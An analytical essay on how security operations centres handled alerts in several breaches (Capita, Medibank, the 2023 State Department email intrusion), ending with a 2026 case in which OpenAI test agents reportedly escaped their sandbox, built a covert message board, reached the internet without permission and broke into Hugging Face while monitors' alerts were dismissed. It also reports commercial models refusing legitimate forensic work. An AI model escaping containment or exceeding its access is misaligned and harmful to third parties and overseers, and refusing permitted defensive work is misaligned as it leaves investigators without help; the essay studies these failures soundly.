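By June 2022 the HSE had fully implemented three of the 83 recommendations, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE pointed out that many of the others would take years. It had replaced daytime monitoring with a 24-hour service and reported that it had recruited a chief information security officer. It also agreed to review the trust relationships that had let the intruders move between organisations.

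The HSE first estimated that the cybersecurity improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. Its entire IT operating budget in 2021 was €82 million. The auditor also recommended that the HSE replace systems that their makers no longer supported. The HSE agreed "in principle" and said that this too would take several years. In August 2022 it had yet to notify the patients and staff whose data the criminals had stolen.

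## Capita, 2023: a high-priority alert left for 58 hours

At 08:00 on 22 March 2023, the security operations centre at Capita, the British outsourcing company, received a high-priority alert about an employee's laptop. Staff did not isolate the laptop until 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours later, and by then an intruder had been using a domain administrator account for more than two days. Over the following week the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, including records on about 6.7 million people, and then ran ransomware.

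Unlike Ireland's health service in 2021, Capita had a SOC, which it also sold to other organisations as part of a managed service. The company had around 43,000 employees and administered more than 600 pension schemes. Nearly everything public about its handling of the alert comes from the ICO's penalty notice, which draws on Capita's answers and on reports by Microsoft's incident responders. Capita admitted breaking data-protection law and agreed not to appeal, so no court has tested the findings.

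### From the download to the ransomware

| Date and time | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | The laptop downloaded a malicious script, probably from a website the employee visited | 8 minutes before |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's EDR tool, Trellix, raised a P2 alert, the second-highest priority | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC received an automatic notice that it had missed its response target | 50 minutes |
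| 22 March, 12:21 | The intruder logged in to another machine as a domain administrator | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Trellix detected malware stealing passwords from the laptop's browsers | 29 hours |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantined the laptop | 58 hours |
| 28 March | Staff took three other machines offline and let the laptop back onto the network | 6 days |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declared a major incident | 7 days 1 hour |
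| 29 March, 17:26 | The intruder began copying data out | 7 days 9 hours |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The intruder began running ransomware | 8 days 16 hours |

Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. An analyst who met that target would have started work by 09:00, more than three hours before the intruder logged in as a domain administrator. The slowest of the 16 commercial services the ICO compared had a four-hour target, which would have meant a response by noon, 21 minutes before that login. That would have been very tight, because a response target usually covers the time to start work on an alert, not the time to contain the intruder.

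The ICO concluded that a quarantine within the first four hours would probably have confined the attack to one laptop. This is plausible, since the login at 12:21 is the first the ICO records on any other machine. It is not certain, because Capita never established how the intruder obtained the administrator account and so can't rule out earlier access to another machine. A faster intruder would also have left Capita less time to isolate the laptop. The ICO cites a CrowdStrike estimate that intruders take just under two hours, on average, to move from the first machine to a second.

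The intruder needed only four and a half hours partly because of a weakness that Capita's own testers had reported. When an account logs in to a Windows machine, it leaves a scrambled copy of its password in the machine's memory, which an intruder can steal and reuse. In August 2022, and again in January and February 2023, testers warned that Capita let domain administrators log in to ordinary servers, where they would leave these copies. They recommended restricting these accounts to the few machines that control the network. Capita fixed one of the findings on 22 March, the day of the break-in, and another was still open. The ICO thinks the intruder probably got the account by stealing a password copy in this way.

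The regulator penalised Capita both for responding late to the alert and for failing to follow the testers' advice across the whole network. If Capita had followed that advice, the late response might have done far less harm.

### An alert in plain English

Capita's alert was much easier to understand than the alerts Target's staff received in 2013, which were labelled "malware.binary". It contained the phrases "Threat Alert – High", "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", along with the laptop's network address and the number of the runbook to follow.

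The second and third phrases are standard names for steps in an intrusion. Credential access means stealing passwords, and privilege escalation means getting control of a more powerful account. An analyst who took them at face value at 08:00 would have known roughly what the intruder was about to do, and the intruder did both within about a day. The alert was reason enough to take the laptop off the network while somebody checked, even though such tools are often wrong and Capita says it did not at first connect the script with QakBot, the malware that the script went on to download.

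### One analyst and a queue

Capita often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for an organisation of its size. From November 2022 to March 2023, the SOC answered between 19% and 29% of its P2 alerts within the hour, against a target of 95%. It missed its target for every priority level in both the six months before the attack and the six months after.

Capita told the regulator that the SOC had been dealing with "a considerably higher than normal level of alerts". In the first three weeks of March, the SOC did receive 22% more alerts a day than its average since September, and twice as many P2 alerts. But it had performed worse in December and January, when it received fewer alerts, so the increase in March doesn't explain much of its failure.

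A little queueing theory shows why one analyst may not be enough, even when one analyst could in principle get through the work. Suppose alerts arrive at random and take 20 minutes each on average, with some much quicker and some much slower. If *u* is the share of the shift that the analyst spends on alerts, then

average wait before the analyst starts = 20 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)

In an invented example, alerts wait an average of 20 minutes if a lone analyst is busy half the time. If the analyst is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is three hours, because there is so little slack that each backlog takes a long time to clear. A second analyst working from the same queue would cut the wait to about five minutes. If alerts arrive faster than the analyst can handle them, the queue grows until people start to skip some. The ICO redacted Capita's daily alert counts, so outsiders can't work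 out how busy its analysts were. But a SOC that misses its one-hour target three times in four is presumably busy enough that a little more work makes the wait much longer.

Even so, a queue explains a wait of several hours better than one of 58. In March the SOC was still answering about a quarter of its P2 alerts on time, and it had no P1 alerts open that morning. Analysts must have been dealing with newer P2 alerts while this one waited. It isn't clear why, but the response target may have played a part. If managers judge a team by the share of alerts it answers within an hour, answering one that is already late doesn't improve the figure, so analysts have a reason to take newer alerts first. There is no evidence that Capita's analysts reasoned this way, but it is a known risk of such targets, and the remedy is to track the age of the oldest open alert as well.

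The notice at about 08:50 was meant to deal with this situation. By the regulator's times, it arrived ten minutes before the hour was up, and nobody has explained why. It went to the SOC, the same team that was already behind. Roughly three in four P2 alerts were running late, so notices like this must have arrived all day, and one more would hardly have helped an analyst work out which late alert mattered.

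Capita's senior managers knew the SOC was struggling. They received a request for more money in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. According to a later assessment of Capita's security, the SOC often had only one analyst per shift until November 2023. By March 2024 it had more than twice as many analysts as in December 2022. The ICO took this as proof that Capita could have afforded the extra analysts sooner.

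### The second detection

At 13:06 on 23 March, Trellix detected QakBot recovering and decrypting passwords on the laptop. This should have changed how staff saw the case, because QakBot is a well-known forerunner of ransomware and its operator could use the passwords on other machines. Until then, staff had only an alert about a suspicious script, which someone reading quickly might have hoped the EDR software had dealt with.

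The alert stayed at P2. The SOC had already taken 29 hours, and another 29 passed before the quarantine. The ICO found that Capita should have raised the alert to P1 once it had signs of QakBot and Cobalt Strike, which the intruder had also downloaded. It criticised both the staff and the tool, which it thought would have upgraded the alert automatically if set up competently.

For the second point, the regulator relied on the manufacturer's claim, in its data sheet, that users can contain threats "with a single click". Sales material is weak evidence of what Capita's installation could do. The underlying complaint is stronger. Software assigned the alert's priority from the information available when it arrived at 08:00, and nothing in Capita's process required anyone to review that priority later. In a system like this, new evidence about a laptop can join the queue as a separate alert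 instead of moving the earlier one to the front.

Capita's account suggests that someone did connect the two detections and act on them, but a day late. The company told the regulator that on 24 March "this alert was escalated due to the detection of credential dumping", meaning the theft of stored passwords.

Upgrading the alert to P1 immediately, on the afternoon of 23 March, would have been too late to confine the intruder to the laptop, because the administrator login had happened almost 25 hours earlier. But Capita would still have had more than six days to act before the first data was stolen. An analyst would also have had good reason to check where else the intruder had used the stolen passwords, and could have started with unexpected logins by "backupadmin", the account the intruder had taken. It was a service account, and Capita told the ICO that it should never have been accessing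 anything from an employee's machine.

### A clean laptop

When the SOC did act, it took most of the steps expected in a malware runbook. It quarantined the laptop and told the employee and their line manager to run a full antivirus scan and change passwords. On 28 March staff confirmed that the script was gone, the employee's scan found nothing, and the laptop went back onto the network with some continued monitoring.

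This is the payroll clerk's case from the first section on a much larger scale. The intruder no longer needed the laptop, so reconnecting it may have done no harm, and as far as anyone knows the scan of it was accurate. But changing the employee's password did not affect the backupadmin account. Between 24 and 28 March the intruder used Cobalt Strike and BloodHound, a tool that maps which accounts can reach which machines, to explore and spread through the network.

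An analyst who was days behind and had a long queue had good reason to stop after a clean scan instead of following the runbook's instruction to find out how far the attack had spread. That instruction had also become much harder to follow. At 09:00 on 22 March it probably meant checking one laptop, but by the evening of 24 March it meant searching the network of a company with tens of thousands of staff for an attacker who was logging in with a valid password.

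On 28 March, the day the laptop came back, staff noticed suspicious activity on three other machines and took them offline. The next morning Capita declared a major incident and brought in outside forensic investigators. It had therefore recognised the attack eight hours before the intruder began copying data, but it still lost almost 975 gigabytes. By 31 March the intruder had some control of eight domains, the separately managed parts of Capita's Windows network. Taking a few machines offline at a time doesn't remove an intruder with that much access. Cutting the whole network off from the internet on the morning of 29 March would probably have stopped the copying, but it would also have disrupted services for hundreds of clients. Ireland's health service had faced much the same choice the day before ransomware ran on its network.

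The stolen files included bank details, passport scans, health information and criminal-record checks, though not for everyone affected. The ICO found no evidence of significant actual harm, but it found a high potential for harm because nobody can take the data back.

### Capita's objections

Capita disputed the claim that it had done nothing for 58 hours. It said its EDR software had stopped the suspicious process immediately, and that the SOC, unable to take the laptop off the network at once, had raised a ticket to have it removed.

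The ICO replied that Capita had not mentioned the stopped process in its earlier answers, that the incident log did not clearly show it, and that the script had in any case run long enough to download QakBot and Cobalt Strike. Its press summary, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), does acknowledge "some immediate automated action". The ICO's main point, that there was "no effective response" for 58 hours, is still fair, because stopping one program while leaving the laptop connected did not stop the intruder.

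Capita did not say when the SOC raised the ticket. If an analyst raised it on the morning of 22 March, somebody had read the alert, believed it and asked for the laptop to be disconnected, and the delay came from whoever was supposed to do that. A second analyst would not have helped much in that case. If the ticket dates from 24 March, the alert had been waiting in the queue until then. The missed-target notice and the SOC's general record make the later date more likely, and the ICO evidently assumed it, but the published evidence doesn't settle the question.

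Capita also objected that the one-hour target was internal, not a legal or contractual duty, and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by judging the company against it. Capita said the target was deliberately ambitious and that some of its client contracts set no response times. The ICO answered that the law requires appropriate security measures, that these include a company's own procedures, and that the ICO must look at whether they work in practice. It had also compared other services and found that an hour was a normal target.

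Capita has a point that holding companies to their own targets encourages them to set slack ones. But Capita took 58 hours, so this case didn't depend on the difference between one hour and two.

### From £45 million to £14 million

The ICO fined two companies, the parent Capita plc and its pensions subsidiary, which held most of the stolen records.

| Stage | Capita plc | Pensions subsidiary | Total |
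|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed in April 2025 | £25m | £20m | £45m |
| Recalculated from turnover and seriousness | £32.9m | £25.2m | £58.1m |
| Cut by 65% as disproportionate | £11.5m | £8.8m | £20.3m |
| After settlement in October 2025 | £8m | £6m | £14m |

The second row is higher than the original proposal because it is an intermediate step. The legal maximum for the parent was 4% of the group's turnover, or £96.9 million. The regulator started at 40% of that for seriousness, took off 20% for mitigating factors and added 5% because the parent was responsible for security across the group. The subsidiary's maximum was half the parent's, but the regulator started at 65% of it because many more people were affected, then took off the same 20%. The mitigating factors included Capita's offer of credit monitoring, its contact with other authorities and its admission of liability.

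The regulator then made its largest cut, for reasons that had little to do with the alert. Both fines arose from the same facts, and the same group, whose profit margins were thin, would pay both. The regulator also gave weight to Capita's admission and to its own duty to consider economic growth. It took off the last £6.3 million because the settlement saved the time and cost of an appeal.

The ICO rejected nearly all of Capita's arguments about the alert and still called the company negligent, so the reduction does not mean that it came to think better of Capita's SOC. The £14 million fine covers the weak controls on administrator accounts, which the regulator dated back to 2018, as well as the 58-hour delay. Even after the cuts, it is among the largest fines the ICO has imposed over a cyberattack, though below the about £20 million British Airways paid, according to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines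 Capita £14m for data breaches*.

### Medibank, 2022: alerts in an email inbox

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, alleges a much longer delay at Medibank, a health insurer. According to the OAIC's *Medibank data breach alleged timeline infographic*, an intruder with a stolen administrator login entered the company's network around 23 August 2022. Over the next two days, the EDR software sent several alerts to the security operations team's email inbox, and staff did not properly triage or escalate them. According to JWS's *AIC v Medibank*, a law firm's summary of the allegations, Medibank did not react until 11 October, nearly seven weeks later, and 520 gigabytes of data were stolen. The breach affected 9.7 million current and former customers. The OAIC sued in June 2024, and Medibank said that it "intends to defend the proceedings", as iTnews' *Medibank taken to court by Australia’s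 privacy watchdog* reported. The case was still before the Federal Court in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security* (2026), so Medibank's defence may yet change this account. If the allegations are right, Medibank's process failed at an earlier step than Capita's. Capita's alert had a priority, a deadline and a runbook but no analyst with time for it, whereas an email inbox has none of these unless someone is assigned to read it.

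## US State Department, 2023: an unreliable rule that was checked anyway

On 16 June 2023 an analyst in the US State Department's SOC saw several alerts about access to the department's email. They came from a rule the SOC had written itself, which had raised false alarms before. The SOC rated the matter as moderate but still investigated it, and contacted Microsoft, which runs the email service, the same day. Capita, by contrast, had left a high-priority alert unaddressed for 58 hours three months earlier.

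The intruders had been reading email at other organisations for about a month by then, and State was the first victim to notice. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a group of federal officials and outside security experts who reviewed serious cyber incidents for the US government. It took evidence from 20 organisations, including State and Microsoft. The review's account of the SOC comes largely from State's own briefing, and many of its footnotes read only "Anonymized", so outsiders can't check everything.

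### The rule called "Big Yellow Taxi"

State's email was on Exchange Online, which runs on Microsoft's computers. Customers can't install their own monitoring software there, so they depend on the logs Microsoft provides. One of these, MailItemsAccessed, records when someone opens or downloads messages from a mailbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entries include the user, the network address and the type of mail program. If desktop Outlook copies a whole folder, the log lists only the folder, because an entry for each message would make the log very large.

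State's SOC had dealt with unusual access to mailboxes for three years and used this log to build its own alerts. Staff first listed every application that accessed State's mailboxes and worked out how each one normally behaved. They then wrote a rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when activity departed from those patterns. In June it flagged an application ID that did not normally access mailbox items there, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), which describes the detection without naming the department.

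The Board confirms that the rule had produced false positives but doesn't say how many or why. The rule's design suggests that they came from harmless changes, since an unfamiliar application in the log is usually new software, an update that changed an ID, or an employee trying a different mail program. The rule could detect an unfamiliar application, but a person had to find out whether it was harmful.

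This design had the advantage of not depending on how an intruder got in. Exchange Online accepted these intruders' logins as valid, so a rule looking for failed passwords would not have detected them. But they still had to read the email, and CISA, after later imitating the attack as far as it could, concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. In July 2023 CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed them.

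### A moderate alert before a long weekend

State's SOC noticed the first anomalies on Thursday 15 June and the rule's alerts on Friday. Staff worked through the holiday weekend with Microsoft's help, and by Monday they had established that an intruder had accessed six email accounts.

The accounts also showed what the intruder was after. State's SOC quickly recognised that their owners were supporting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing, and the Board said this helped considerably with the rest of the analysis. An unknown application reading six unconnected mailboxes might be a badly configured program, but espionage is a much better explanation when all six belong to people preparing the same diplomatic visit.

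Detecting the intruders did not stop them, because only Microsoft could close the route they were using. They accessed six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June, and investigators later found another, bringing the total to 13. They took about 60,000 emails from State. However, State told the FBI that the access had begun on 13 June, only two days before its SOC noticed the first anomalies.

The Board says that the alerts showed activity "that could have been considered normal". An analyst who remembered the earlier false positives could reasonably have closed them, and would usually have been right to, because real intrusions are rare. The alerts were probably no more certain than many that other organisations dismiss, and State found the intrusion because it chose to check them. FireEye had made a similar decision in 2020, when its staff asked an employee about a second phone.

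State's analyst had some advantages. The analyst received several alerts, which followed the anomalies of the day before. The rule also supplied the application's ID and details about the mailboxes, so the analyst could ask whether State used that application and whose email it was reading. It may also have helped that the SOC had written the rule, since its staff knew what it was meant to catch.

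The Board doesn't describe the individual checks or say why the analyst made them. The reason could have been a written procedure, a team habit or one person's curiosity. The Board also doesn't say how quickly State expected staff to deal with a moderate event, but the rating didn't stop the SOC from calling Microsoft before it had proof.

### From stolen tokens to a stolen key

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves the login took place. The user's browser sends the token with each request, so the user doesn't have to keep typing a password. A thief who copies the token from a laptop or phone can also use the account.

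Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used a familiar method of this kind, such as compromising a device or stealing login details. This was reasonable because only one customer had complained, and a break-in at one customer is much more common than a failure in the system that checks everyone's logins.

The assumption delayed other investigators. Microsoft's initial advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from devices, particularly those running Apple's iOS. The centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory turned out to be wrong.

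On 26 June, ten days after State's call, Microsoft discovered that its identity system had not issued the intruders' tokens, so they could not have been copied from a user's phone. They were forgeries, digitally signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Exchange Online used such signatures to decide whether a token was genuine, so anyone with the key could make tokens for other people's accounts.

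The key should not have worked. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, and it was only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. But Microsoft had delayed its removal, and a flaw in Exchange Online let consumer keys open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

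Microsoft's staff worked overnight, and by the end of 27 June they were highly confident that the intruders had forged the tokens with a stolen key. The company then gave the incident its highest urgency rating. The Board also says that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, two days before it made the discovery, but doesn't explain this slightly odd chronology.

Disabling the key gave Microsoft a much better detector than Big Yellow Taxi. Its own systems no longer used the key, so any attempt to sign a token with it had to come from the intruders. Microsoft used these attempts to work out whom the intruders had targeted.

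Microsoft could have had something similar earlier. Google, for example, keeps a record of many of the tokens it issues, so it can recognise one it did not create. The Board thought Microsoft would probably have stopped or discovered the attack without State's help if it had been able to detect forged tokens. An alert about a token that nobody issued should also produce few false positives. No customer could have built that alert, so State had to rely on a less certain one.

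The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic warning about old keys. The company couldn't say how the intruders had got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, then realised it had no evidence for an essential part of it, and did not correct the post until March 2024.

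Microsoft was also slower than State to share information before its investigation was finished. It delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details, and was reluctant to share data before it was more certain of the cause. CISA eventually approached Microsoft with its own findings. People at SingHealth had also waited to be certain before reporting.

### Victims who took the warning for spam

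The intruders accessed email at 22 organisations, including four foreign government bodies and three think tanks, and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft first publicly estimated that about 25 organisations were affected, according to MeriTalk. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The Board reports that the intruders, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, are believed to have ties to the Chinese government.

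Microsoft notified the owners of personal accounts by email, text message and pop-up. Some thought the messages were spam and ignored them. Bacon was suspicious of an email prompting him to change his password, so he changed it without using the link. He learned what had happened from the FBI a month later. Changing a password also gave little protection against someone who could forge tokens.

These people had received a correct alert and dismissed it for much the same reason a SOC analyst might, since most unexpected emails about passwords are harmless or fraudulent. The FBI then arranged for every account owner it had identified to hear from the government too. The Board recommended a distinctive warning on people's phones, like the "amber alerts" that American authorities send about missing children.

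### A log that cost extra

State could read the MailItemsAccessed log because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, a costlier package for government customers. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had done the same. Without the log, they could not have generated the alert that State received, however good their analysts were.

The Commerce Department also had a SOC, but it learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft initially dated the intruders' first access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but later logs showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce after the discovery, but this only recorded new activity, so Commerce could not examine what had happened earlier. The British investigators had the same difficulty with the victims in their investigation.

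Buying the licence after an attack would also have been a poor way to start using a rule like State's. A team needs records of normal activity before it can recognise an unusual application, and if the intruder is already active when those records begin, the intruder's application may look normal.

In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would give customers with standard licences the log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost, and keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90. CISA's director said in the announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, that CISA and Microsoft had been working on this for over a year, so the intrusion may have hastened a change that was already under discussion.

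The wider release of the logs still took time. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect's complaint that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed until September 2024. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced access for all federal agencies, regardless of licence. A preview was available to other standard customers by May 2024, according to arishojaswi's *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (2024), on Microsoft's security blog. Microsoft had told customers that January that it expected to complete the full release by mid-September, but CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) dates the completion to June.

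In January 2025, small-business licences gave access to the logs, but Microsoft did not yet turn on auditing by default for those customers. An organisation that had changed a mailbox's audit settings might also have to change them back before the log would work. The more expensive licence still offers longer storage and faster ways to export data.

The Board said that charging extra for security logs "should stop". It recommended that every cloud provider give customers a free record of all access to their business data and keep that record for at least six months.

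### What an ordinary organisation could copy

State had far more help than most organisations could expect. CISA specialists were already searching its network for intruders when the alerts arrived, and the National Security Agency joined the response. Within days the government used a legal order to obtain a copy of a server the intruders had rented. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in any depth and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The case is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary company with the log would have caught these intruders.

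But money doesn't explain everything. Commerce, also a federal department with its own SOC, had no alert to check. Target and Capita were large companies whose alerts were arguably stronger than State's, and neither acted in time. Once State had its alert, it needed an analyst with time to look and a willingness to call the supplier without proof. A smaller organisation can manage both if its rule doesn't raise too many alerts. Suppose each check takes two hours. Two alerts a week would take about 200 hours a year, which many security teams could manage, while 50 a day would take 100 hours every day. State's actual number isn't public, so it's hard to say how much patience its SOC needed.

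The rule might be easier to copy in a small company, where everyone may use the same two or three mail programs. Someone would still have to write it and keep the list of programs up to date. CISA's playbook gives examples of searches but no alert thresholds, because those depend on what is normal in each organisation. A small customer might also have had more trouble getting Microsoft to investigate, since a call from the State Department about its diplomats' email is hard to ignore.

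## Hugging Face, 2026: an intrusion by AI agents found by combining signals

Over the weekend of 11 to 13 July 2026, an intruder moved through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The State Department had caught its intruders with one rule, but Hugging Face recognised the break-in by combining many weak signals. A week later, it learned that the intrusion was the work of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had broken out of the test.

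OpenAI's monitoring had also raised alerts. Two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated one, traced it to the test and let the test continue.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published a first account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

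### From Saturday morning to Monday afternoon

The agents got past the controls meant to confine them to OpenAI's test environment, and then past Hugging Face's defences. According to the event log in OpenAI's report, they first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

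The agents therefore had about 57 and a half hours, almost exactly as long as Capita left its compromised laptop connected. Some accounts give four and a half days. The company's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), starts on 9 July, but for the first two days the agents were mostly preparing on other organisations' machines, where Hugging Face had no monitoring.

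The agents took passwords, keys and private source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) doesn't give the time of the first signal or say whether anyone received a page (an urgent call to whoever is on duty) over the weekend. The company wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday. It also listed as an improvement that a high-severity signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which it would have had little reason to announce if a page had gone out promptly on Saturday. The tools probably raised signals over the weekend that nobody treated as urgent until Monday, though someone may have been looking into them earlier.

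A page on Saturday afternoon could have greatly reduced the damage, because the agents did not yet have administrator-level access. They had already copied some credentials, so cutting off the agents at that point would not have prevented all of the damage.

### Adding up weak signals

Hugging Face uses language models to triage its telemetry. A language model can assess whether a command or log entry looks out of place even when no rule covers it, and it can process far more entries than a Tier 1 analyst. Hugging Face said this system first detected the attack by separating real signals from "the daily noise", and that "the correlation of those signals" flagged the compromise.

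The signals needed combining because each was weak. Rob T. Lee wrote for SANS that the agents' early exploration appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the thresholds for escalation. An analyst judging them one at a time would have been right to dismiss nearly all of them.

An example shows how much combining signals can help. Suppose the odds that an intruder controls a given server are 1 to 10,000, and that an odd event is ten times as likely on a compromised server as on a healthy one. After one such event the odds are 1 to 1,000, which is too low to justify waking anyone. After three different events, each equally strong evidence, the odds are 1 to 10. After five they are 10 to 1 in favour of an intruder, or about 91%.

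The multiplication works only if the events are independent. If a software update causes all five at once, they are worth little more as evidence than one event. A person or program also has to recognise that the events belong together, which was difficult here because the agents were active on several systems and kept changing their approach. In a passage of the timeline that skybrian posted to a discussion site under the title *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company described having to correlate "thousands of low-signal events" while the agents continued to try new routes.

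Hugging Face's two accounts seem to disagree about how well the company combined its signals. The first credits correlation with finding the intrusion. But noze, summarising the second, reports that several layers of the company's security tools produced signals and that correlation was missing, because the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have. Both can be true if the signals were combined late. In that case, the tools would have worked on Saturday, but the combined evidence that justified an emergency response would have become available only towards the end.

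If that is what happened, the new paging rule fixes only part of the problem, because it pages someone for every high-severity signal but not for a signal that the software has rated too low. Capita had the same weakness, since its process never required anyone to review an alert's priority after new evidence arrived. Hugging Face said it had improved its detection as well as its alerting, so it may have fixed both parts of the problem.

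Hugging Face also did not say whether a program or an analyst linked the signals, so it is unclear how much of the work the software did. Nor did it say how many harmless events the language models flagged in an ordinary week. The company has some commercial interest in crediting AI with the discovery. Benchmarks for AI investigators try to measure how often such systems succeed, which a single case cannot show.

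People then cut off the agents' access, closed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and called in outside investigators and the police. By 16 July they had concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It seemed to be built on a tool for security research, but they did not know which model it used or who was running it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack.

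### Reading more than 17,000 events

Once the agents were out of its systems, Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what they had done. It later counted about 17,600 recovered actions, in 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Most of the actions had failed, but nobody could tell which ones mattered without examining them.

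Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days.

Investigators needed a complete list of the stolen credentials, but the agents had encoded much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic.

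Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but they refused. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems could not distinguish investigators from attackers. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anybody can download and run. They ran it on their own machines, so the analysis did not send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

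The refusals affected the investigation but, as far as the company reported, not the detection. A refusal during triage would have been more dangerous, because an analyst may never learn about an event that the model refused to assess. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost. Because running models is its business, it was unusually well placed to switch to another one. A hospital or a shop might have had no alternative if its supplier's model refused to help.

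Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Lee made the same recommendation and thought that arranging an exception with a provider was no substitute. He said in his article that he co-wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

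Even with a model that would help, the evidence was hard to interpret. The agents had left test code around the network that investigators could not tell from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee reported that the team rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding was expensive, but it meant the team did not have to prove that each suspicious file was harmless.

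### What OpenAI's staff saw

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. A commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

OpenAI's staff had four chances to notice what the agents were doing, according to its report.

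| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Not reported | Not reported |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | Agents taking ExploitGym were responsible | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared server failed | Agents had gained administrator control of the server | Rebuilt the server, and resumed testing on 7 July |
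| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Agents taking ExploitGym were responsible | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

On 27 June the responders did much of what an investigator should do. They looked beyond the port sweep, traced it to the right test, and found that the agents were using a shared server to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

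OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but one possible reason is that a hacking test provides an innocent explanation for almost any sign of hacking. An analyst who traces a port sweep to a program supposed to attack things may consider the case solved. But the agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, and the test gave them no reason to exchange messages through a server meant for downloading software. Those messages should have led somebody to ask what the agents were trying to do together.

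Eight days later that knowledge had apparently not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Its staff treated the server failure as a software problem. They took the server offline, fixed the flaws and told the server's maker about them. These steps were useful, but the agents were still trying to get outside help with their tasks, and on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, they reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they also rebuilt the message board by a completely different method.

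If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, fixed the same flaws and restarted it, the attack might still have happened, because that is roughly what happened in July. To prevent it, staff would also have had to understand why the agents kept looking for ways out.

OpenAI's log shows no OpenAI alerts between 8 and 13 July, when the agents were preparing and carrying out the attack. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. "Missed" describes July better than June, because in June the responders had found the evidence and judged that it could wait.

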